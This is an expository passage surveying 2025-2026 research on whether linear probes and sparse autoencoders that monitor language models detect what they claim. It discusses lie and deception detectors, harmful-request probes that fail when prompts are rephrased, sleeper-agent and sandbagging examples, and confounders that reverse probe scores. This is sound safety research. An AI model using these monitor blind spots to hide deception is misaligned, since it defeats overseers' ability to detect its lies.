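Outsiders also have a harder time testing deployed probes than they had testing saliency maps in 2018. Adebayo and colleagues could download Inception v3, randomize its weights and publish the results without permission. Repeating the test on the probes that monitor Gemini would require the probes, their training labels and the activations of a model that Google does not release.

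## 2025 to 2026: Randomization tests applied to probes

The tests of 2018 had only one trained object to randomize, the network. A probe is a second trained object with labels of its own, so a "random baseline" for a probe can mean several different experiments:

| What researchers randomize | What they retrain | What a high score after randomization would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The probe | The label is readable from a model that has learned nothing |
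| The labels the model learned from | The model, then the probe | The label is readable from a model that never learned how inputs and labels go together |
| The labels the probe learned from | Only the probe | Something is wrong with the evaluation |
| The probe's direction | Nothing | Almost any direction separates the two groups |

The first two rows correspond to the 2018 tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The shuffled-label controls in recent probe papers usually belong in the third row. They retrain the probe but not the model, and they are much easier to pass.

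### Shuffling the probe's labels

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained probes to tell whether a set of retrieved documents answers a question, fails to answer it or contradicts itself. The probes' accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 language models. When the team retrained them on random labels, accuracy fell to 0.332, which is chance for three equally common classes.

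As with the part-of-speech probes, ordinary shuffling almost guarantees that the control's accuracy will fall, whatever the real probe relies on. Suppose dangerous prompts in a dataset are twice as long as harmless ones, and the real probe only measures length. Shuffling removes the link between labels and length along with the link between labels and danger, so the control drops to chance and the real probe appears to pass the test.

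In Huq and colleagues' data, the contradictory sets contain a document and a near copy with a different answer. A probe that detected only the repetition would also pass the shuffled-label control. Their other baseline, a classifier that used only word counts, is more informative. It reached an accuracy of 0.356, so the probes were not relying on vocabulary alone.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used probes on four models to predict whether a medical answer is correct. Their shuffled-label probe had an average AUROC of 0.488, which they took to confirm that the real signal was "correctness-driven". The real probe averaged 0.775 on questions from the collection it was trained on, but its AUROC fell by 0.21 on another collection of medical exam questions. Mishra and colleagues conclude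 that the signal depends partly on how a dataset is built, a dependence that the shuffled-label control did not reveal.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trains an attention probe to predict which answer the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 will give to a multiple-choice question. The probe reached 87.98% accuracy, compared with 28.24% when trained on random labels. This control was meant to ensure that the probe was not "learning the task on its own". But a probe can't learn any task from random labels, so the control would have failed even if the original probe had learned the task by itself. Training the same probe with the true labels on a model with random weights would be a better test. The paper's conclusion is probably still right, since a small probe is unlikely to learn enough to answer exam questions by itself.

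The control does catch some mistakes, such as trying many layers and reporting the best result on the test data. If a probe has no real signal, its accuracy on 200 balanced test examples will typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points around 50%. The best of 80 independent layers would then reach about 58%, but so would the best of 80 shuffled-label probes, which would expose the problem. This works only if the researchers also select the best layer for the control. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares many real probes with many shuffled-label probes. It counts a result as a success only if the difference is statistically significant and the real probes' average is at least 5% higher.

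### Random directions

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. In each of six models, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, while a random direction stayed near 0.5. They concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness.

This conclusion is too strong because random directions are a very weak baseline. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given direction is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. If two groups of activations lie five standard deviations apart along one direction, and the activations vary equally in all directions, that direction has an AUROC of over 0.999. Along a typical random direction, the groups are only about 5/64, or 0.08, standard deviations apart, which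 gives an AUROC of about 0.52. The gap between these AUROCs would be the same whether the groups differed in evaluation awareness, topic or punctuation. In this study, the ordinary prompts came from real chat logs and the test prompts from a benchmark on honesty, so they differed in many ways.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) draws its random directions from a distribution with the same statistics as the trained probe. It also compares the probe with simple classifiers that use prompt length or special tokens. These classifiers are harder to beat than the random directions.

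A random-direction baseline is more useful when researchers report the highest of many results. Heidari and colleagues also measured whether the probe's score on a prompt correlated with statements in the model's output that it was being tested. They took the strongest correlation at any layer. For Qwen3-32B it was 0.188, which could pass for a weak effect without the random-direction baseline of 0.134. In four of the six models, the probe did worse than the baseline.

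Random directions are also a reasonable control for interventions, as they were in amnesic probing. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) shifted activations along probe directions to see whether a model's judgements of blame changed. They compared this with equally large shifts along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label control is a good addition because its direction comes from the same fitting procedure as the real one.

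### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some gave positive results by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with the language model BERT, giving it random weights and running 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in the activations have a statistically significant correlation with whether a review is positive, and a probe does better than guessing. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. It would not flag a probe that performs far above chance on a trained network but no better than on a random one.

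For those cases, the paper proposes comparing the trained model with null models, meaning networks built to lack the mechanism in question. The researcher creates B null models, fits a new probe to each and computes

p = (1 + number of null models with T_null ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1),

where T_obs is the score on the trained model, such as its accuracy, and T_null is the score on a null model. If training made no difference, the trained model would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The formula gives its chance of placing at least as high as it did.

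Suppose a probe scores 90% on a trained model, where guessing would score 50%. On 20 copies of the model with random weights, it averages 84%, and none of the copies reaches 90%. The p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy had reached 90%, the p-value would be 2/21, or 0.095. With only ten copies, the p-value could not fall below 1/11, so no result could meet the threshold.

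The p-value does not measure how large the difference is. In this example, the probe is 90% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the random ones, so training accounts for only six of the 40 points above chance. A paper that reported only "90%, compared with 50% for guessing" would greatly overstate what the model had learned. Six points can still matter, since they cut the error rate from 16% to 10%.

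Testing several layers requires more null models. With 12 layers, the simplest correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, and p can't get that low with fewer than 239 null models. A solution that needs fewer is to pick the best layer in every network, trained or random, and compare only those.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and geography

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each.

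The first task is detecting sentiment in 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, a layer fails if five or more of the 100 random networks do at least as well. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, so the result doesn't prove that training adds nothing.

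Random networks do well here because sentiment depends heavily on single words. A random network still gives "awful" the same starting vector every time. The experiment averages the activations over each sentence, so "awful" tends to shift the average in a similar way wherever it appears. The probe can learn to recognize that shift even if the network doesn't represent the word's meaning.

The second task is to identify parts of speech, using 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

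The third task is to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open language model. This time the null models kept the trained word vectors, or embeddings, and had random weights only in the layers above them, so the comparison shows what the trained layers add. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explains, was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and about 25 standard deviations better by the end. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, but someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed its entire R² to the layers.

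The paper lists other null models, including partially trained networks and networks whose activations have undergone a random rotation. Rotation is useless as a null model for a newly fitted linear probe. If R is the rotation, w the probe's weights and h an activation, then

(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h,

so a probe with the weights Rw gives exactly the same scores as before. Rotation is a useful control for claims about individual neurons, because it mixes them together.

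### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Training a probe requires labeled examples, which auditors often don't have. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. If one direction is active mainly in passages about fraud, an auditor could use it as a fraud probe.

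In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the 2018 weight randomization test to sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on three randomized versions of those models. For the first version, they redrew every weight, matching the average and spread of the trained weights. For the second, they kept the trained embeddings and redrew the rest. The third was the model before training.

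To score a direction, a language model reads passages in which the direction is active and writes an explanation, such as "words for family members". A language model then reads passages with some words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the right words are marked. The score is the AUROC of these judgements.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The smallest randomized models scored relatively low, so the problem got worse with model size. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector for every word, so that "dog" never had the same vector twice. The scores then fell almost to chance. A randomized network can evidently produce explainable directions as long as each word keeps its own vector.

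Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models in what the directions respond to. They used entropy to measure how widely each direction's activity spreads across tokens, so a direction that responds only to "dog" has zero entropy. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, most directions responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. An explanation such as "active on the word *dog*" is easy to get right, which helps to explain the random models' high scores.

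Heap and colleagues say their study does not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Other measures can be used to distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for readable features in the raw dimensions of activations. Its average score was 0.801 for a trained Qwen model and 0.608 for a random one, and none of the 175 features it looked for reached its threshold of 0.75 in the random model. The paper attributes the random model's score to similarities between word vectors that persist through random layers.

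Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the model, fixing either its directions or their patterns of activity at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.72. Random directions did so badly in the experiments on evaluation awareness because they were tested one at a time. With thousands to choose from, some will happen to line up with a concept.

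### When shuffling is too easy

Patil and colleagues tested a different kind of null model on networks small enough to retrain many times. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied networks that solve equations from physics. Each network takes a position x and a time t and outputs the solution u. One of them solves the Burgers equation, which describes how shock waves form:

u_t + u·u_x = ν·u_xx.

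The subscripts stand for derivatives and ν is a constant. Training rewards the network for making the two sides equal but doesn't provide the value of each term. The team asked whether a linear probe could read the diffusion term, ν·u_xx, from the network's last hidden layer.

Shuffling the values of the term across positions and times would be a poor control. Neighbouring points in a smooth field have similar values, for example 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Activations in any network of this kind, trained or not, also change smoothly, so a probe can often fit these values. After shuffling, the values might run 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, which a probe on smooth activations can hardly fit. Probes therefore fit every physical quantity in the study much better than its shuffled version, including quantities that untrained networks represent as well as trained ones.

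The team instead compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. A result counted only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the results from these null models. For the diffusion term of the Burgers equation, the probe's R² was 0.66, and the 95th percentile was 0.07. The team then recorded five predictions before training networks on new equations, and all five held. In the clearest case, a Burgers equation with a different starting condition, the probe's R² was 0.99, and the 95th percentile was 0.15.

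Such a result could come partly from the network's output, which the last hidden layer determines. To check this, Patil and colleagues predicted the diffusion terms from position, time and the output alone. The R² was between 0.36 and 0.70 on the three new equations, compared with about 0.99 for the hidden layer. This suggests that the networks had computed something about the diffusion terms that was not easy to read from their outputs.

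The heat equation's solution, by contrast, is so smooth that probes recovered it almost perfectly from every network, including the untrained ones. Yet the trained network had learned to solve the equation with an error of 0.1%. So when a probe fails to beat the null models, the model may still have learned the quantity, and the researcher needs a harder test to find out.

### A matched model without the behaviour

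A network trained on a different equation is close to the one used in the 2018 label test, which also worked but had learned something else. The literal equivalent for a language model would be training it on text with the words in random order. It would learn word frequencies but no grammar, so almost any probe would work better on the real model. Shuffling the words, like shuffling a smooth field, destroys far more than the property under study.

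A better equivalent is a matched model that differs only in the behaviour the probe should detect. For the sleeper agent that inserts security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a matched model would receive the same amount of training on the same prompts, but always with safe code as the correct answer. If the probe also separates 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts in that model, it may be detecting the date, which would not help an auditor tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

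One matched model isn't enough, because two models can differ by accident. By the formula above, p can't reach 0.05 with fewer than 19 matched models. Patil and colleagues could use that many because their whole study took about three and a half hours on one graphics card. Developers of large language models could fine-tune copies of an existing model, but training 19 frontier models from scratch isn't feasible.

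Researchers have one imperfect substitute, the base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares a base model with its safety-trained version, giving both identical input tokens, including chat formatting, so that only the weights differ. A probe's score on the base model then limits how much of its success researchers can credit to safety training.

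Heidari and colleagues made a similar comparison with Olmo 3, a family of open models available at several stages of training. Test prompts and ordinary conversations were already partly separable in the base models. Separation improved after the first round of assistant training, when the models learned from example answers, and then stayed about the same. Assistant training therefore strengthened a distinction the models had already learned from ordinary text. That distinction may be evaluation awareness, or just the difference between chat logs and benchmark questions.

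### A random network can still be useful

A probe on a random network can still be a useful classifier. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested networks that turn EEG recordings into activations for a probe. On one benchmark, the AUROC was 0.793 with trained weights and 0.691 with random ones. On another, the random weights did better, with 0.667 against 0.570, though that comparison used only three pairs of runs. A hospital that wanted the best classifier for the second task would have reason to choose the random network, but its score would not be evidence of what training had taught a network about the brain.

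Random networks can support more than word recognition. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embedding layers of language models and left the inner layers at their random starting values. Heap and colleagues note that the models still learned surprising algorithmic abilities. A probe that is flexible enough may likewise build a working classifier from what a random network computes.

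How a good score on a random network affects an audit therefore depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Google's misuse probes are meant to detect something about the user's request. If they worked equally well on a random network, they would still block the same attacks, and Google would not need to run a trained model to get the activations. If a probe is meant to detect something about the model's state, such as whether the model represents its own answer as a lie, only the improvement over a suitable null model can count as evidence, and even that may come from something else the model learned.

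To test a claim that a probe predicts future behaviour, researchers can keep the labels from the trained model but take the activations from a network with random weights, run on the same text. Any information those activations carry about the trained model's next action must come from the text. If they predict that action as well as the trained model's own activations do, a monitor without access to the model's activations could make the same prediction.

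## 2025 to 2026: Probes that learn something other than the intended concept

A probe that works better on a trained model than on a random one has found something the model learned, but not necessarily the concept the probe was meant to detect. In the probe's training data, the lies may also break an instruction, or the harmful requests may share similar wording. A probe that learns such a confounder passes the randomization tests as easily as one that learns the intended concept. Yona and Greenfeld raised confounding as an objection to the tests of saliency maps, but here it affects the probe itself.

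### A truth probe that detects obedience

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 if the statement does what the user asked and −3 if it doesn't. In the training data the user always asks for a fact, so true statements have the activation (1, 3) and false ones (−1, −3). Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one gives a probe with the weights (2, 6). It scores every true statement in the training data 20 and every false one −20, mostly because of the second number.

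This probe passes all the tests. It does badly on a model with random weights, as it should, because that model has learned nothing about truth or obedience. It also passes the shuffled-label and random-direction controls, but so would a probe that measured only prompt length. Even an intervention would seem to confirm the probe, because a model that follows instructions does use the second number.

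If the user now asks for an answer in square brackets, a true answer without brackets has the activation (1, −3) and scores −16, while a false answer with brackets has (−1, 3) and scores 16. In this comparison, the probe ranks every false answer above every true one, so its AUROC drops from 1 to 0. An AUROC far below 0.5 is often a sign of this kind of reversal.

Including both situations in the training data fixes this, but someone has to think of the confounder first. If the two situations are equally common, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the probe's weights become (2, 0).

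### Harmful requests, or requests worded like attacks?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that detect harmful requests on seven models with 4 to 72 billion weights. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98%. The team then trained probes on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one harmful dataset, and tested them on other datasets. On Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained with the harmful dataset BeaverTailsEval classified 85.6% of new harmless prompts correctly, but it caught only 13.0% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 16.7% of those in AdvBench. A probe trained with a different harmful dataset caught 0.5% and 0.4%. No probe on any of the models caught more than 43.4% of the prompts in either HarmBench or AdvBench.

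These figures depend on a single threshold, and HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts. The probe may still have ranked many of them above harmless ones, and the threshold may have been too high for the new data. Wang and colleagues don't report an AUROC, which would show how well the probe ranked them. But a deployed probe also needs a threshold, and with this one its operator would have missed most of these requests.

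Wang and colleagues also tested a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy within the same datasets was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. The usual test therefore can't rule out that the probes relied on words, though this result doesn't prove that they did. The team did not run the word counter on new datasets, so its accuracy there may be higher or lower than the probes'.

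In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the rewrites, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The content was harmless both times, so the probes were responding largely to the phrasing. They also responded to specific words. On a set of safe questions with violent vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, their false positive rate was 40% to 80%.

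Some of the false alarms may come from the odd wording of sentences about making "a bread". But the training data also did little to prevent the probes from relying on style. Every training prompt in the typical style of an attack was harmful, so style predicted the label as well as content did.

Probes performed nearly the same on base models as on their instruction-tuned versions, which have also had safety training. Probes on both kinds of model were about 99% accurate within their training datasets. On AdvBench, they caught 33% to 47% of harmful prompts with the base models and 34% to 43% with the tuned ones. The probes' high scores therefore don't depend on anything the models learned in safety training. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, also reached 94% to 98% accuracy within their datasets.

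When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four collections. The models could therefore tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the probes failed because they had learned to detect something else.

### Fifteen personas that deny the facts

For lies, the model's own text doesn't indicate the right label, and confounders are harder to notice. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for them systematically. Two of its four authors, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, come from saliency research. Samek led the 2015 study that tested heatmaps by deleting pixels.

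The team had three language models play 15 characters who deny established facts. Five are real-world characters, such as a flat-earther; five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts describe the character but don't tell the model how to answer. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. Von Klinski checked that the assistant's answers were right and that the character's contradicted them.

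In this form, the dataset has a confounder. All the false answers follow a prompt that sets up a character, and all the true ones follow "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could get a perfect score by recognizing the prompt. As a control, the team placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that the flat-earther's prompt, for example, comes before both "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round".

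The shared prompt brings its own complications, since the true answer is now out of character and less likely. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built three more tests, each of which sets truth against one possible confounder:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, nearly all answered wrongly, another wrong answer is much more probable than a right one.
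- **Persona belief.** The prompt introduces Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. The true answer contradicts her belief without breaking an instruction.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a number in square brackets, and the question is 7 + 6. The true answer is "(13)" and the false one "[11]".

The team ran these tests on eight kinds of linear probe from earlier work, one of them in two versions, and on a new probe of their own. They differ mainly in their training data. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that every true answer ranks above every false one, were:

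| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
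| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

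In the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes fall below chance, most of them far below. The exception ranks most answers the wrong way round when the prompts are separate, so it doesn't succeed either. The AUROC of Apollo Research's type of deception probe, in the third row, looks respectable with separate prompts but drops below chance when both answers follow the same prompt.

The "Did you lie?" probe's failure under the shared prompt was related to the characters' prompts, not to the presence of text that the model would not have written. The model would not have written the true answer under that prompt, so the team also placed both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt, where the model would not have written the false answer. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.328 under the characters' prompts to 0.991 under the assistant's, and the average AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.798.

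### Training on true answers that break an instruction

The new probe is trained on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. In some examples, the prompt also includes an instruction to answer "No" to any question, followed by the question of whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both replies, with "Yes" labelled as honest. The honest reply in these examples disobeys the instruction and is the less likely answer, so neither obedience nor likelihood predicts the label throughout the training data.

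The perfect scores in the three special tests are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, because they designed the training data to remove these confounders. The 0.976 under the shared prompt is better evidence, since the training data contain no characters. The probe also scored 0.978 when both answers followed the assistant's prompt, where truth and obedience agree again, so it has not merely learned to favour disobedient answers.

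Changing where the probe reads the activation also helped. The simplest probe in the table reads it at the last word of a statement. Reading the activation at the marker that ends the assistant's turn instead raised the AUROC under the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898 without new data. Putting the statements into chat format made little difference to that figure, and adding the examples with forced answers then raised it to 0.976. In the compliance test, only these examples helped, raising the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.

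Results were more mixed on two smaller models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Some earlier probes passed the compliance test on these models, and on Gemma 3 one of them slightly beat the new probe under the shared prompt (0.934 versus 0.900). The new probe did worst on fictional characters, with an AUROC of only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 in all three special tests but 0.171 under the shared prompt. Some other confounder must be causing this gap, and nobody has identified it.

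### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most of the lies in these datasets were prompted, either directly or by assigning the model a role. Auditors worry more about lies that nobody requested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026) separated prompted lies from unprompted ones. Its detector is a linear probe trained on DolusChat, a collection of conversations in which the assistant knows something sensitive and either reveals or conceals it. The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B.

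Those figures combine both kinds of deception, and nearly all the deceptive answers came from prompts that instructed the model to deceive. For the larger model, only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers came from prompts without that instruction. A detector that was perfect on the instructed answers and did no better than chance on the other 4% would still have an AUROC of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98.

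To examine the spontaneous cases, the team compared each deceptive answer with a truthful answer to the same question and counted how often the deceptive one scored higher. It did so in 90% to 100% of pairs when the deception was instructed, but in only 53% to 72% when it was spontaneous, where guessing would give 50%. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

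Hollinsworth and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Many worked through omission or euphemism, and some were barely lies. In one case, a logistics system had let explosives through its checkpoint. The answer labeled deceptive disclosed this in almost the same words as the truthful answer, and the detector's scores for the two differed by less than 0.01. The label itself may be wrong. The results show that the headline AUROC is a poor guide to how well the detector catches spontaneous deception, but they don't show how it would handle a blatant lie that nobody requested.

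Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, obtained much better transfer on Llama 3.1 70B between instructed deception and spontaneous deception, where the model has an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on the spontaneous cases, and one trained on spontaneous deception had 0.999 on the instructed cases. If that asymmetry holds for other models, developers should collect spontaneous lies for training, although they are harder to find.

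Transfer was weaker when the probe also had to name the type of lie. After training on instructed examples, it recognized 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. The directions for the two settings overlapped partly, with a cosine of about 0.5, far above the chance value of 0.011. Another language model wrote Luikham's scenarios, and nobody has confirmed that they are realistic. The two studies' results probably differ more because of how obvious the lies were than because of the models, which are closely related.

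### From one kind of lie to another

A probe often fails to transfer even among lies of a similar kind. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues) is a benchmark of lies that models told for different reasons and about different things. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven types of probe on four parts of the benchmark, using the model Mistral Small 3.1. The table shows the AUROCs of two probes for each part. The first is an ordinary linear probe that was trained on other data and reads activations two-thirds of the way through the model. The second is a reference probe that was trained on half of the part being tested and reads the activation after a follow-up question about deception.

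| What the model lies about | Trained on other data | Trained on the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Being a human or an AI, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing how to carry out a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last two figures for the ordinary probe are again well below chance. One possible reason is that a model denying dangerous knowledge is doing what its safety training rewards, so a probe that detects disobedience would classify the denial as honest. Moustafa and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that more complex probes gave no general improvement.

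The reference probe shows that something in the activations separates the lies from the honest answers. But its training and test data come from the same source, so it can rely on confounders in that source, as the probes for harmful requests did.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) offers better evidence that useful directions exist and that probe training doesn't select them. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on stories in which a character has a reason to deceive, then tested them on other forms of deception. The AUROC was 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test.

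They then expressed the training activations in terms of their 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Using labels from the new data, they found a set of 8 to 15 components that was enough for good transfer. Probes trained only on the stories but restricted to these components reached 0.929 and 0.832. Using the components that an ordinary probe relied on most gave no better transfer than using the full activations.

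In practice nobody has labels for the new data, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples at both ends of each component, describe how they differ, and rate how well that difference would carry over to other situations. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components gave an AUROC of 0.881 for insider trading and 0.662 for sandbagging. This closes 78% of the gap between 0.706 and 0.929 for insider trading, and 25% of the corresponding gap for sandbagging. The study covers a single small model, but it suggests that people can sometimes recognize a confounder from examples before the probe fails.

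### Probes for particular threats

Perhaps no single probe can detect every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, and the layer and tokens the probes read. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

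The team then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and outright lying. Across ten datasets, the usual probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and choosing the best type for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is too optimistic because the team chose the types after seeing the results, and one of 16 candidates will often do well by luck.

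They used two tests to check how much of the advantage was luck. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each type in advance, and the matching probe beat the usual one for 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the top three for only eight. As a control, they trained probes on harmless behaviours, such as joking or role-play, whose scores formed a separate group from those of the deception probes. Targeting therefore helps, but an average of 0.797 is still far from what monitoring requires.

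One example from Natarajan and colleagues fits the results on compliance. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or downplay damaging facts. When it answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, the usual probe flags the answer as deceptive, but the probe for outright lies does not. They suggest that the usual probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. They take the importance of the instructions as a sign that probes detect intent, but a probe that detected departures from instructions would also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded.

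### Asking the model to classify before reading the probe

Prompted probing changes the input instead of the training labels. Tillman and Mossing's version asks the model about the property before reading its activations, which makes sense given that the models of Wang and colleagues could identify harmful requests when asked. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, wanted to know which part of the question helps. They tested probes for harmful requests on datasets that they had left out of the training data, drawing on 13 datasets in all. The table shows the change in AUROC, in hundredths, when they added different sentences after the user's message:

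| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A request to classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| A request to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The labels A and B have no stated meaning, yet they helped about as much as the meaningful ones, so the gain can't come from dangerous words in the added text. The first two rows show that extra text alone does little on Llama and Qwen. The improvement was modest on average but larger where the probe had been weak. On HarmBench, for example, the AUROC on Llama rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The attention probes and similar designs that Google uses also improved.

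Because meaningless labels work, David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness. Asking for a classification seems to arrange the activations so that a probe transfers better, whatever it detects. That may be enough for an operator who only wants to block attacks. The probe did catch more attacks at a 1% false positive rate with meaningful labels than with meaningless ones.

### A larger training set with known confounders removed

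*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) makes the strongest case for probes so far. The team overlaps with the one behind the July study. They assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and half of the conversations contain a lie. They matched honest and deceptive examples for length and number of messages, and limited each source to 8,000 examples so that none would dominate. When they included lies written by the model itself, they added examples by other writers so that authorship would not reveal the label. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

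Many of the conversations end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is honest and "No" is a lie after a true answer, and the reverse holds after a false one. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the reply alone nor the truth of the first answer alone predicts the label, so the probe has to combine them.

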